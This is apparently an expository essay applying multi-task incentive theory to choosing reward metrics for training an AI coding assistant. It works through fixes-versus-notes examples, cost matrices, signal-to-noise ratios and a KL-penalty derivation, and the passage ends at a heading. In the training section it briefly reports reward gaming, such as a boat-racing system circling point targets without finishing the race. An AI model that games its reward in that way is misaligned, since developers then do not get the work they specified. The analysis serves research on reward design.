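If noise causes no loss, the congruent metric is best however much the tasks differ in difficulty. The developer can then set the bonus so that the agent receives the full value of any extra work, and because the agent also bears the full cost of effort, it makes the same choices as the developer would. The developer doesn't have to adjust the metric for difficulty because the agent already takes it into account. Tilting the metric would only do harm. In the example, a metric with a ratio of 0.8 would yield 62% of the first-best surplus, while the congruent metric would yield all of it.

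The congruent metric can also be best for some objectives when tasks differ in difficulty. Schnedler's condition that tasks be equally hard and independent is needed only for the congruent metric to be best for every possible objective. For example, if the developer values only fixes, and work on notes doesn't affect fixes, the best metric responds only to fixes, no matter how hard they are.

The result also depends on holding the signal-to-noise ratio fixed. In the example, the developer could make the grade more sensitive to notes by making it less sensitive to fixes, without changing the ratio. This is seldom possible with real metrics. A judge might mark notes much less consistently than fixes, so a grade based mostly on notes would be noisier. The surplus could then fall even if the developer adjusted the grade in the direction given by Schnedler's formula.

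Whether two metrics have the same signal-to-noise ratio depends on the units used to measure effort. According to Schnedler, people sometimes justify the assumption of equal costs by saying that these units are arbitrary, so one can always choose units in which the tasks are equally costly. In the example, counting each old unit of fixes as three new ones would do this. The agent's behavior and the surplus would stay the same, but the signal-to-noise ratio would change. If the congruent metric and the tilted one, with weights of 0.8 to 1, both have a ratio of 1 in the old units, their ratios in the new units are about 0.16 and 0.65.

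The rule for equally hard tasks still holds in the new units, but it can't choose between these two metrics because they no longer belong to the same group of equally clear metrics. Changing how one counts the work changes which metrics count as equally clear, but not the surplus from any given metric, so a developer with two actual candidates should compare their surpluses directly. Schnedler's result is a good reason not to assume that the more congruent candidate is better, but one can't apply "favor the easy tasks" as a rule without considering the noise.

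### A congruent metric can produce lopsided effort

When tasks differ in difficulty, we have to check separately whether the metric resembles the objective and whether the agent's effort does. Thiele (2007), in *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations*, calls the first property congruence and measures it by the angle between metric and objective. Thiele calls effort *distorted* if it isn't proportional to the objective's weights, and measures distortion by the angle between effort and objective. The two angles are the same if the agent is equally good at every task, which is why we need only one in the equal-cost model.

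Distorted effort isn't necessarily a problem. The ideal plan in the example is distorted by this definition, because it puts more effort into notes than into fixes although fixes are worth four times as much. Thiele shows that only a congruent metric leads the agent to divide effort in the ideal way, whatever the agent's abilities. That ideal division will itself be distorted if the agent finds some tasks easier.

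A developer could instead require effort in the same proportions as the objective, with four units on fixes for every unit on notes. Since fixes are nine times as hard, the metric would need to be 36 times as sensitive to fixes as to notes. Someone might choose this metric to protect hard, valuable work. The table compares it with the two metrics above.

| Metric | Weights, fixes to notes | Angle between metric and objective | Angle between effort and objective | Share of first-best surplus, no noise cost | Share of first-best surplus, r/q = 1 |
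|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted toward notes | 0.8 to 1 | 37° | 71° | 62% | 24% |
| Congruent | 4 to 1 | 0° | 52° | 100% | 14% |
| Tilted toward fixes | 36 to 1 | 12° | 0° | 72% | 7% |

Of the three metrics, the one that produces undistorted effort is never the best, and when r/q is 1 it is the worst. At that level of noise, the metric that distorts effort most yields the highest surplus. Checking whether an agent's effort "matches priorities" would therefore be a poor way to judge the metric.

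In Thiele's formula, the employer's profit depends on distortion, the cost of the effort that the metric induces, and noise combined with risk aversion. Reducing distortion raises profit if the other factors stay the same, but they seldom do, because changing the metric's weights also changes how much effort the agent makes and what that effort costs.

### Two agents may need different metrics

The ranking of metrics also depends on which assistant does the work. Suppose a developer values fixes and notes equally, so d = (1, 1), and has two assistants. For assistant A, fixes are nine times as hard as notes, with the same cost matrix as before. For assistant B, the difficulties are reversed. The two candidate metrics, both free of noise, are the hidden test suite, which responds only to fixes, and a checker that responds only to notes.

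| Assistant | Share of first-best surplus, test suite | Share of first-best surplus, notes checker |
|---|---|---|
| A (finds notes easy) | 10% | 90% |
| B (finds fixes easy) | 90% | 10% |

The notes checker is nine times as valuable as the test suite for A, and the reverse is true for B. Precision and angle to the objective give no reason to prefer either metric, since both are perfectly precise and both are at 45 degrees to the objective.

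This example doesn't involve noise, so the effect it shows is different from Schnedler's tilt. Neither metric is congruent, and each neglects one task completely. The loss is small when the assistant would have achieved little on the neglected task anyway. In Thiele's formula, too, the ranking of metrics depends on abilities even when the agent doesn't mind risk.

The published version, *Task-specific abilities in multi-task principal-agent relationships* (Thiele 2010), concludes that the signal-to-noise ratio is not generally enough to rank metrics when there are several tasks. According to the working paper, however, the metric with the highest ratio is best for every agent if all the candidates have the same relative sensitivities to the tasks. For example, if two judges respond to fixes and notes in the same proportions, but one judge's grades are less noisy relative to how strongly they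 respond, the developer can choose that judge without knowing the assistant's abilities.

A developer whose metric is fixed can also choose the assistant to suit it. With only the test suite, the developer would get nine times as much surplus from B as from A, while with only the notes checker, A would yield nine times as much as B. If the developer could use the right metric for each assistant, the two would be equally valuable. Thiele uses this kind of reasoning to explain why equally valuable employees might have different incentive contracts for the same job, and why firms that measure performance differently might prefer different people.

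These conclusions come from theory. Nuño-Ledesma's laboratory experiment supports the rule that effort follows a metric's sensitivities, but its two tasks were equally hard, so it can't show whether a tilted metric would have done better.

### What if only the agent knows which task is easy?

Using either result requires information that an employer may not have. Schnedler notes that the employer must know both the agent's costs and the value of each task. The agent has a reason to misstate those costs. Letting the agent design the scheme wouldn't solve the problem, since the agent often doesn't know how much each task is worth to the employer. An AI system's abilities can also change during training, so a measurement made at the start might not stay accurate.

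Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, studied what an employer can do when only the agent knows which of two tasks is easier for them. In their model, one type of agent finds task 1 easier and the other finds task 2 easier. Working on one task makes working on the other harder, and the employer benefits most when the agent does a reasonable amount of both.

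An agent who knows exactly how the bonus works concentrates too heavily on the easier task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no transparent scheme with pay linear in measured performance can get both types of agent to work on both tasks. Offering agents a choice of contracts doesn't help either.

Their alternative is to leave the agent uncertain about the weights. The employer announces two bonus formulas, one favoring each task, and commits to picking one at random after the agent has done the work. An agent who dislikes risk will then do some of both tasks as insurance. The researchers compare this to an argument about hospital performance measures. Its proponents pointed out that students who can't predict the exam questions are safest studying the whole syllabus.

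The agent needs more pay to accept the extra risk from this uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues find that some transparent scheme is better if the employer already knows which task the agent finds easier, if the agent isn't risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if balance between the tasks isn't valuable enough. Random weights can be better when, for instance, the agent only slightly prefers one task, because a small incentive is then enough to balance the effort.

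The case for giving easy tasks more weight is also weaker when balance between tasks matters. Schnedler's objective is a weighted sum, so enough good notes can make up for missing fixes. But if notes are worth little without a working fix, a metric that mostly rewards notes could lead to a lot of effort and very little value. Before giving an easy task extra weight, a developer would have to check that doing more of it is still useful when the hard task isn't done.

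## When does a noisy, broad metric beat a precise, narrow one?

A broad metric can be worth its extra noise if the developer values the additional tasks it covers. In the earlier example with equally hard, independent tasks, the judge's grade was better than the test suite when the grade's variance was below 2. A broad metric can be better even when the developer does not value the additional tasks, if work on them makes the valued task easier and noise is harmful enough.

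The second case comes from Budde, whose example has two abstract tasks. Here they are the coding assistant's fixes and notes.

### When writing notes makes fixing easier

Suppose the developer wants only working fixes, so d = (1, 0). The narrow metric is a test suite with sensitivities (1, 0). Its score has a variance of 1, because it depends partly on which bugs come up. The broad metric is a judge's grade with sensitivities (1, 1) and a variance of 2.

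Both metrics have a plain signal-to-noise ratio of 1. The test suite is perfectly congruent with the objective, while the grade is at 45 degrees to it, so the grade's squared cosine is ½. If the tasks were equally hard and independent, the test suite would yield twice the surplus.

Now suppose the tasks are complements, with the cost matrix

K = [[1, −½], [−½, 1]].

The cost of effort is a₁² − a₁a₂ + a₂², where a₁ is effort on fixes and a₂ is effort on notes. The marginal cost of effort on fixes is 2a₁ − a₂, so each unit of effort on notes lowers it by 1. This might happen if working out the evidence for a diagnosis helps find the fault.

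As before, the assistant adds effort to each task until the next unit costs as much as it earns. With the test suite, fixes earn s per unit and notes earn nothing, so

2a₁ − a₂ = s and 2a₂ − a₁ = 0,

which gives efforts of (⅔s, ⅓s). The assistant writes some notes even though they earn nothing, because they make fixing cheaper. The developer would choose the same mix. The first-best efforts are (⅔, ⅓), for a surplus of ⅓.

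With the judge's grade, both tasks earn s per unit, so

2a₁ − a₂ = s and 2a₂ − a₁ = s,

which gives efforts of (s, s). The assistant now writes too many notes for each fix. But for the same bonus strength, it also puts 50% more effort into fixes than it would with the test suite.

At the best bonus strength for each metric, the surplus is 2/(6 + 9r) with the test suite and 1/(4 + 4r) with the grade, where r is the agent's risk aversion. The two are equal at r = 2, and the grade gives the larger surplus when r is higher.

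| Risk aversion, r | Share of first-best surplus, test suite | Share of first-best surplus, judge's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 75% |
| 1 | 40% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 11.8% | 12.5% |
| 20 | 3.2% | 3.6% |

### Where the advantage comes from

Suppose the developer wants the assistant to put effort e into fixes. The bonus strength has to be e with the grade and 1.5e with the test suite, because the assistant responds less to the test suite.

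The cost of noise is ½rs²σ², which is ½r × 2.25e² for the test suite and ½r × 2e² for the grade. The grade is noisier but imposes less risk because a weaker bonus is enough. However, the assistant puts e into notes with the grade and only half as much with the test suite, so the total cost of effort is e² with the grade and 0.75e² with the test suite. The grade therefore saves 0.125re² in risk and wastes 0.25e² in effort. The saving exceeds the waste when r is above 2.

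With these tasks, the grade, which is the broad metric, can outperform the test suite only if its variance is less than 2.25 times the test suite's. If both variances were 1, the grade would be better once r exceeded 0.4. If the grade's variance were 3 instead, it would be worse for every r. If the test suite had no noise, the grade could never be better, because a noiseless, congruent metric achieves the first-best surplus.

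In Budde's example, the broad metric (the grade) can beat the narrow one (the test suite), but only by a small margin. The grade yields at most 12.5% more surplus than the test suite, and the difference is at most about 0.7% of the first-best surplus. The grade does better only once noise has removed three quarters of the possible value.

The gain can be larger if the tasks help each other more. With −0.8 in place of −½ in the cost matrix, the grade is better once r exceeds about 0.4, and it can yield up to 62% more surplus. If the interaction is weaker than about −0.41, the grade is never better when the plain signal-to-noise ratios are equal. A developer therefore needs to know roughly how much notes help with fixing, not just that they help.

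### Congruence and noise, adjusted for cost

In the example, the grade has the same signal-to-noise ratio as the test suite and is less congruent, yet it can be the better metric. This seems to contradict the earlier result that surplus depends on congruence and the signal-to-noise ratio. Budde resolves this by redefining both quantities to account for the cost matrix. With the new definitions, the surplus is again the first-best surplus multiplied by two fractions.

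The first fraction is the generalized measure of congruence:

(d′K⁻¹y)² / ((d′K⁻¹d)(y′K⁻¹y)).

This fraction compares the efforts the metric induces with the efforts the developer would ideally choose. As in the equal-cost model, it is the share of the first-best surplus that remains if noise causes no loss. For the grade, d′K⁻¹y is 2, d′K⁻¹d is 4/3 and y′K⁻¹y is 4, so the fraction is ¾ instead of ½. The efforts the grade induces are much closer to the ideal than ½ suggests, because the ideal also includes some notes.

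Budde describes this fraction as the squared cosine of the angle between the two effort vectors. That is correct only if the cost matrix defines lengths and angles, so that costlier departures from the ideal count for more. The ordinary angle between (1, 1) and (⅔, ⅓) is about 18 degrees, and its squared cosine is 0.9, which isn't the share of surplus that the developer keeps.

The second fraction accounts for noise. It equals q̂/(q̂ + 2r), where

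q̂ = y′K⁻¹y/σ²

is the *cost-adjusted signal-to-noise ratio*. Unlike the plain ratio, it gives more weight to sensitivity where the agent can respond cheaply, including where effort on one task makes another cheaper. A metric with a high adjusted ratio is *responsive*, meaning that its expected score rises readily with the improvements that the agent can make at low cost.

The adjusted ratio is 4/3 for the test suite and 2 for the grade. (Budde's paper gives 8/3 and 4, twice what the formula yields, and two of its equations print K instead of its inverse. Neither error affects the result that the grade is the better metric when r exceeds 2.) At r = 5, the noise fraction is about 0.118 for the test suite and 0.167 for the grade. Multiplying the grade's noise fraction by ¾ gives the 12.5% in the table.

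In the 2006 working paper, Schnedler reached the same adjustment by asking which ratio must be held fixed for the congruent metric to be best again. Schnedler's third proposition shows that, among ratios of this general form, only the cost-adjusted one works for every objective. It works because, by the decomposition, candidates with the same adjusted ratio have the same noise fraction, so only congruence can separate them, and a metric proportional to d has a congruence of 1.

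For example, if the grade had a variance of 3 instead of 2, its adjusted ratio would be 4/3, the same as the test suite's, and it would yield exactly three quarters of the test suite's surplus for any value of r.

The same adjustment explains the tilt toward easy tasks that Schnedler found, because a metric tilted that way has a higher adjusted ratio than a congruent metric with the same plain ratio.

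Schnedler also shows that a measure of a metric's clarity can restore the rule for every objective only if that measure depends on the agent's costs. The developer therefore can't judge clarity from the metric alone.

### When notes take time away from fixing

If the assistant has a fixed budget of text or time for each bug, notes and fixes are more likely to be substitutes. Reversing the sign of the interaction gives

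K = [[1, ½], [½, 1]],

so each unit of notes now raises the cost of further fixing by 1. The objective and the two metrics stay the same.

With the grade, the assistant's efforts are (⅓s, ⅓s), a third of what they were when the tasks were complements. The grade's congruence falls to ¼ and its adjusted ratio to ⅔, while the test suite's remain 1 and 4/3. Because the test suite is higher on both measures, it is the better metric at every level of risk aversion. It yields four times as much surplus as the grade when r is zero and nearly eight times as much when r is very large.

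| Relation between tasks | Congruence of the grade | Adjusted ratio, test suite | Adjusted ratio, grade | Better metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements (−½) | ¾ | 4/3 | 2 | Grade if r is above 2 |
| Independent (0) | ½ | 1 | 1 | Test suite |
| Substitutes (½) | ¼ | 4/3 | ⅔ | Test suite |

When the tasks are substitutes, the formula gives efforts of (⅔s, −⅓s) with the test suite. The negative effort on notes makes sense if effort is measured as a change from what the assistant would do without a bonus. An assistant that already writes notes nobody wants should write fewer of them, and a bonus based on the test suite encourages it to do so.

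If the assistant starts with no notes, its effort on them can't go below zero. With the test suite, it puts ½s into fixes and nothing into notes, and the surplus is ¼/(1 + 2r). With the grade, the surplus is still 1/(12 + 36r), because the assistant's effort on both tasks was already positive. The test suite is again better for every r, by a factor of between 3 and 4.5, so its advantage doesn't depend on allowing negative effort.

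Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that a principal can encourage one of two substitute activities either by rewarding it or by rewarding the other less. The grade fails here because it rewards notes, which compete with fixes for effort. Replacing it with the test suite removes that reward. If notes and fixes were complements, rewarding notes would help, because it would also encourage fixes.

The cost matrix covers only interactions in the agent's effort. Tasks can also be complements because the developer gets more value from a good note when the fix works. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that interactions in the agent's cost enter directly into their formula for the best bonus, but interactions in the principal's benefit do not. A developer who says that fixes and notes "go together" might mean either kind of interaction, but only the kind in the agent's cost supports Budde's argument for the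 broad metric.

Whether tasks are complements or substitutes also matters when performance measures are linked. *Interrelated Performance Measures, Interactive Effort, and Incentive Weights* (2008), a theoretical study of bonus contracts, finds that making profit more sensitive to the other measures, and so to effort, can lower profit when efforts are substitutes, although one would normally expect more sensitivity to help.

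### If the developer values the notes too

So far, the broad metric has rewarded work with no value of its own. Suppose instead that the developer values fixes and notes equally, d = (1, 1), and that the test suite has no noise. Now the grade is the congruent metric, while the test suite is precise but narrow. Developers usually have something closer to this choice in mind when they compare tests with a judge.

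Complements now help the *narrow* metric. With the interaction at −½, rewarding fixes alone leads the assistant to write half the ideal amount of notes, because notes make fixing easier. The test suite yields ¾ of the first-best surplus, compared with ½ when the tasks are independent. The grade is better only if rσ², its variance multiplied by the agent's risk aversion, is below ⅔. For independent tasks, the limit is 1. (In the earlier equal-cost example it was 2, because effort cost half as much there.)

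When the tasks are substitutes, the better metric depends on what the assistant would do without a bonus. If it already writes notes and can cut back on them, rewarding fixes makes it write fewer notes, much as the factory workers in Fujian let quality fall when they could earn a bonus for quantity. The test suite then yields only ¼ of the largest possible gain, and the grade is better as long as rσ² is below 2.

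But if the assistant starts with no notes, it has none to cut. The test suite leads to half a unit of effort on fixes and none on notes, for a surplus of ¼. This is ¾ of the first-best surplus, which is only ⅓ because competing tasks are hard to do together. The grade is therefore better only if rσ² is below about 0.22.

| Relation between tasks | Share of best possible surplus, noiseless test suite | Grade is better if rσ² is below |
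|---|---|---|
| Complements | ¾ | 0.67 |
| Independent | ½ | 1 |
| Substitutes, notes can fall below their starting level | ¼ | 2 |
| Substitutes, assistant starts with no notes | ¾ | 0.22 |

The last two rows have the same metrics, objective and cost matrix, but the developer can accept nine times as much noise in the grade in one row as in the other. The case for a broad metric is strongest when the neglected task is valuable and the agent already does it but would stop. The case is much weaker when the agent was never going to do the task and the task is hard to combine with its other work.

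### Can one redefine the tasks to remove the interaction?

We can redefine the tasks so that they no longer interact, instead of adjusting the formulas. Budde does this with the eigenvectors of the cost matrix, which are combinations of the original tasks whose costs are independent of each other.

When fixes and notes are complements, one such combination is the total amount of work, a₁ + a₂, and the other is the difference between the two tasks, a₂ − a₁. Increasing the difference costs three times as much as an equally large step along the total, because the tasks help each other and lopsided work gives up some of that help. After rescaling to make them equally costly, the new tasks are

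â₁ = √3(a₂ − a₁)/2 and â₂ = (a₁ + a₂)/2,

and the cost of effort is simply â₁² + â₂².

The developer must also express the objective and the metrics in the new terms. The grade's sensitivities become (0, 2), so it responds to the total but not to the difference. The objective's weights become (−1/√3, 1), because the developer wants more work in total and wants it to lean toward fixes. The ordinary squared cosine between the grade and the objective is ¾, and the ordinary signal-to-noise ratios are 4/3 for the test suite and 2 for the grade. The cost-adjusted formulas gave the same figures for the original tasks.

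*Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard* (Budde, 2007) justifies using the equal-cost model by noting that redefining the tasks and adjusting the objective's weights can capture complements and substitutes. This is useful for proving theorems because results for equally hard, independent tasks then carry over to tasks that interact.

The redefinition is less useful for choosing a metric, because the new tasks are hard to interpret. Doing more of the first new task means more notes and *fewer* fixes, and nobody could sensibly ask an assistant to do "notes minus fixes". The 2006 paper shows that if the original tasks interact, such a redefinition always produces at least one new task that includes a negative amount of an old one.

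If the tasks are complements, one can avoid the negative amounts by choosing combinations that aren't at right angles. In the example, one new task could be a bundle of two parts fixing to one part notes, which is the ideal mix the developer would have chosen, and the other could be notes on their own. The costs of these two are also independent, and an assistant could do both. If the tasks are substitutes, every redefinition that makes them independent and equally costly must include a negative amount of one of the original tasks.

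Neither version saves the developer any work, because finding the new tasks requires the same cost matrix as the adjusted formulas. Using the new tasks also doesn't fix the plain signal-to-noise ratio, because the ratio changes when the tasks do.

### Comparing two metrics

A developer can sometimes rank metrics without knowing how hard each task is for the agent, as in Thiele's case, where the metrics respond to the tasks in the same proportions. Christensen, Sabac and Tian, in *Ranking Performance Measures in Multi-Task Agencies*, derive more general sufficient conditions for ranking measurement systems, including when pay need not be linear in the score.

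In Budde's example, however, no rule based only on the metrics and the objective could rank the test suite and the grade, because the ranking also depends on whether the tasks are complements or substitutes. At r = 5 with complements, the grade yields 12.5% of the first-best surplus and the test suite 11.8%. With substitutes and everything else unchanged, the test suite still yields 11.8%, but the grade yields only 1.6%.

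To compare two such metrics, a developer should first work out how much effort the agent would put into each task under each metric, including any change in its work on tasks the metric doesn't cover. Comparing those efforts with the ideal ones gives each metric's value before noise. The developer should then judge the noise by the cost-adjusted ratio, which measures how strongly the score responds to improvements the agent can make with little effort. The better metric has the larger product of the two fractions, even if it covers tasks the developer doesn't care about or leaves out some they do.

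## Does a theory about paying people apply to training an AI system?

Much of the theory carries over, but for different reasons. A system in training doesn't dislike risk, can't turn down a contract and doesn't get tired. But a common form of training penalizes changes to the system, and this penalty acts like a worker's dislike of effort. A limited number of scored samples also makes noise harmful, much as risk aversion does with people. The match is good when training changes the system a little but poor when it changes the system a lot.

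### Rewards as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield base their case on what economists call incomplete contracts. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every situation, and so would align the agent perfectly with the principal. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every situation, a court can't verify some of the facts that matter, and drafting takes time. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons. In one of their examples, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to circle around the targets that gave points without finishing the race.

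They conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, so developers should look for the best imperfect reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract. This part of the analogy seems to hold because it concerns only the principal, here the developer, who can reward only what someone can measure, whatever the agent is like.

When the agent doesn't mind risk and has enough money, another remedy in economics is to sell the agent the whole project. The agent then keeps all the returns and makes the right choices. The equivalent for an AI system would be to use the true objective as the reward, which developers can't do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a partial version. For example, a developer could reward a system that tags photographs on a social network partly for the size of the network or for avoiding bad publicity. These metrics would be broad but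 extremely noisy, since a single tag hardly affects either.

In one respect, comparing AI training to paying people makes narrow metrics look safer than they are. A person paid only to move boxes will still walk around a vase that the contract doesn't mention, because law, custom and reputation discourage breaking it. None of these affects a robot rewarded only for moving boxes, so it will knock over a vase in its path.

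### What an AI system lacks

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider the objection that employees have goals of their own, while an AI system's goal is supposed to be the one its designer chose. They answer that a conflict of interest arises whenever the stated reward differs from what the designer wants.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal analysis, extends this objection. It argues that incentive schemes rely on self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack, and that giving agents self-interest could create the conflicts the schemes are meant to solve. It also argues that incentives often address the wrong problem. A chief executive who harms shareholders usually has the wrong motives, but a customer-service agent that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar situation lacks competence.

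Training doesn't depend on the model's motives, however. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that the policies produced by reinforcement learning do not, in general, pursue reward, which would make a reward very unlike a wage. The analogy can still hold, because the training algorithm responds to the reward whether or not the model wants anything. Promising a bonus to a finished agent would be different because, as *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out, a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it.

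The point about competence fits the theory of metric choice well, because the cost matrix describes which improvements are easy for the agent, not what the agent wants.

The agent's right to refuse is harder to carry over to training. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) treats training as a contract that the model "implicitly either accepts or rejects", but it is hard to see what rejection would be. In the theory of pay, the right to refuse sets the fixed part of the wage, which drops out of the surplus. It also gives the employer a reason to care about the agent's effort and risk, since an agent who isn't compensated for them will leave. If the agent could never leave, it would bear both without compensation, and the employer would want as much effort as possible. The theory therefore applies to training only if the *developer* loses something by changing the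 model.

Reinforcement learning normally maximizes average reward, so the model needs no extra reward to make up for variability. *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (Zuo, 2024) studies a model of several tasks in which the agent is indifferent to risk and the principal sees a noisy but unbiased signal of effort on each task. If doubling every effort quadruples the total cost, as with squared costs, the best payment for each task is half its value to the principal, regardless of how much the tasks differ in difficulty or how noisy the signals are. Noise becomes a problem again only when the principal has to estimate the tasks' value from data, and something similar happens in training.

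### The cost of leaving the reference model

Developers usually begin with a model that already writes fluently, called the *reference model*, and discourage training from straying far from it. A standard way to do this is to maximize

average reward − λ × KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the reference model, π is the model after training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The *KL divergence* measures how far the new model's outputs have moved from the old one's:

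KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(z) log[π(z)/π₀(z)],

with the sum running over all possible outputs z. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it is large if the new model often produces outputs that were rare before. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Raising the second answer to 23% produces a KL divergence of about 0.07, and raising it to 69% produces about 1.

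Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, also treat the reward as a contract and the language model as the agent. In the usual theory, an agent chooses an action, and that action leads to an outcome. Here the language model chooses the probabilities of the outcomes directly, and the penalty replaces the cost of effort.

Computation can also stand in for effort. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* studies models that receive different prompts but no further training. Each model has a budget, which represents the computation it may use to answer, and limits on which outputs it can produce. For instance, a model might be unable to avoid inventing facts without getting worse at something else.

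The penalized objective has an exact solution, called an *exponential tilt*. The best policy gives each output its old probability times exp(reward/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) contains a short proof. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy, just as the fixed part of a wage doesn't change effort.

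### Difficulty as inverse variance

The derivation below and its example are original illustrations, not published results. The derivation uses the penalized objective and standard facts about Gaussian distributions.

Suppose the coding assistant's reference model makes many attempts at the same bug. Let x be the vector of its performance on k tasks in an attempt, and assume x is Gaussian with covariance matrix G. Each diagonal entry of G is the variance in performance on one task across attempts. The other entries show whether attempts that are good on one task tend to be good on another.

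If the reward is s·y′x, where y is the metric's sensitivities and s its strength, the tilt multiplies the Gaussian density by exp(s·y′x/λ). The result is another Gaussian with the same covariance, whose mean has moved by

δ = sGy/λ.

Two Gaussians with the same covariance and with means δ apart have a KL divergence of ½δ′G⁻¹δ, so the penalty for this change is

(λ/2)δ′G⁻¹δ.

No cheaper change would do, because Dymetman also shows that a tilt reaches a given average with the smallest possible KL divergence.

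The penalty has the same form as the cost of effort a′Ka, with K = (λ/2)G⁻¹. If the tasks are uncorrelated, each task's coefficient is λ divided by twice its variance, so difficulty is inversely proportional to variance. Training can make good attempts more common, but it has little to select from if every attempt is about the same. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) includes a more general bound for rewards whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. The average reward can rise by at most √(2·KL) times a measure of the reward's spread under the reference model, and the Gaussian shift reaches this bound exactly.

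"Difficulty" here means how hard it is to improve the assistant's performance on a task through training, which differs slightly from the usual meaning. Tasks that the assistant always does perfectly or always fails are difficult in this sense, because its performance on them doesn't vary. A bug that most engineers would call very hard may be fairly easy in this sense if the assistant already fixes it in one attempt out of five.

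In training, covariance between tasks takes the place of the theory's interaction between tasks. With two tasks of variance 1 and a correlation of ½, G⁻¹ is proportional to [[1, −½], [−½, 1]], the matrix that Budde used for complements. A negative correlation makes the tasks substitutes. If attempts with good notes also tend to have good fixes, rewarding notes makes good fixes more common too, so the tasks are complements even if good notes don't cause better fixes.

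The correlation has to hold among attempts at the same bug. If easy bugs lead to both good fixes and good notes, the two will correlate across bugs, but training can't use that correlation because the model doesn't choose its bugs.

### Noise as sampling error

The analysis so far assumes that the training algorithm is given the exact relationship between performance and the score. Suppose instead that it has to estimate y from n attempts by the reference model, each with a score of y′x plus random noise of variance σ². Assume that it is also given the performance on each task and uses linear regression. The estimate ŷ is correct on average, and when n is large its errors have a covariance of about (σ²/n)G⁻¹. The errors are largest for the tasks on which performance varies least, because small differences in performance provide little information about how it affects the score.

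Training then moves the model by δ = sGŷ/λ. The developer gains d′δ and pays the penalty, so the average net gain is

(s/λ)d′Gy − (s²/2λ) × the average of ŷ′Gŷ.

The average of ŷ′Gŷ is y′Gy plus the trace of G × (σ²/n)G⁻¹. The two matrices cancel to leave the k × k identity matrix, whose trace is k, so the second part is kσ²/n. The best strength is s = d′Gy/(y′Gy + kσ²/n), which gives

gain ≈ (d′Gy)² / (2λ(y′Gy + kσ²/n)).

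This is the surplus from the model of pay with (λ/2)G⁻¹ in place of K and k/(λn) in place of the agent's risk aversion r.

| Model of pay | Model of training |
|---|---|
| Effort on each task, a | Change in average performance, δ |
| Cost of effort, a′Ka | Penalty for leaving the reference model, (λ/2)δ′G⁻¹δ |
| Difficulty of a task | Inverse of its variance between attempts |
| Complements and substitutes (two tasks) | Positive and negative covariance |
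| Risk aversion, r | Sampling error, k/(λn) |

Noise does harm here, even though nobody dislikes it, because errors in the estimate push the model in useless directions, which also add to the developer's penalty. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a related result without assuming Gaussian performance. When the algorithm overestimates rewards, its loss is at most a constant times the average squared error of its estimates.

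The formula is an approximation for large n. If the regression also estimates an intercept, the exact version replaces n with n − k − 2, which is 96 for 100 samples and two tasks. An algorithm closer to ordinary reinforcement learning would skip the regression and average the product of each score and the deviation in performance. This adds (k + 1)y′Gy/n to the denominator even if the score has no noise. With 100 samples and two tasks, that is about 3% of y′Gy.

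The assumption that the algorithm has access to performance on each task is a larger simplification. In practice, it works with text and can change the model in very many ways. So it would be more accurate to treat k as the number of independent directions the algorithm has to estimate, which could be far more than the number of tasks.

An employer can do little about a worker's dislike of risk, but a developer can reduce sampling error by scoring more attempts. As the number of attempts n grows, the noise term disappears and the congruent metric becomes best, however hard the tasks are, so Schnedler's reason for giving easy tasks extra weight weakens. Difficulty still affects the ranking if no candidate metric is congruent.

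The formula probably shouldn't be used to forecast the benefit of more data, because it predicts that gains level off at a ceiling. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), gains in true reward followed the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons behind the reward, which rises slowly but has no ceiling. The same pattern appeared with exponential tilting.

### A checker and a judge

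Suppose the quality of the assistant's fixes varies a lot between attempts, with a variance of 1, while the quality of its notes and tests barely varies, with a variance of 0.04. If the two are uncorrelated, G = diag(1, 0.04), and the notes and tests are 25 times as hard to improve as the fixes.

One candidate metric is a program that checks only the notes and tests, with sensitivities (0, 1) and no noise. The other is a judge's grade, with sensitivities (1, 1) and a noise variance of 4. With 100 scored attempts and two tasks, the judge's noise term is 2 × 4/100 = 0.08. The table omits the factor 1/(2λ), which is the same for every metric.

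| Weights d on fixes, notes | Metric | (d′Gy)² | y′Gy + kσ²/n | Gain × 2λ | Share of best possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | Checker | 0.0004 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 4% |
| 0.5, 0.5 | Judge | 0.2704 | 1.12 | 0.24 | 93% |
| 0.05, 1 | Checker | 0.0016 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 94% |
| 0.05, 1 | Judge | 0.0081 | 1.12 | 0.007 | 17% |

If the developer values fixes and notes equally, the judge is about 24 times as good as the checker. With λ = 1, the checker raises average performance on notes by 0.02 and does not improve fixes. The judge raises average performance on notes by almost as much, 0.019, and on fixes by 0.46. The checker's precision helps little because it applies to notes, where the model can hardly improve. The judge's noise variance would have to be about 1,300 for the checker to do as well.

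If the developer cares almost entirely about notes, the checker is between five and six times better. The judge could produce the same 0.04 improvement in notes only at a strength that would also raise fixes by a full unit. The penalty would then be 0.52, while the two improvements together would be worth 0.09. Even unlimited samples would raise the judge's figure only from 0.0072 to 0.0078.

The ordinary measure of congruence gets both rankings right but badly understates the first gap. When the weights are equal, it gives the judge 1 and the checker ½, a ratio of 2 instead of 24.

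### Is the penalty a real cost?

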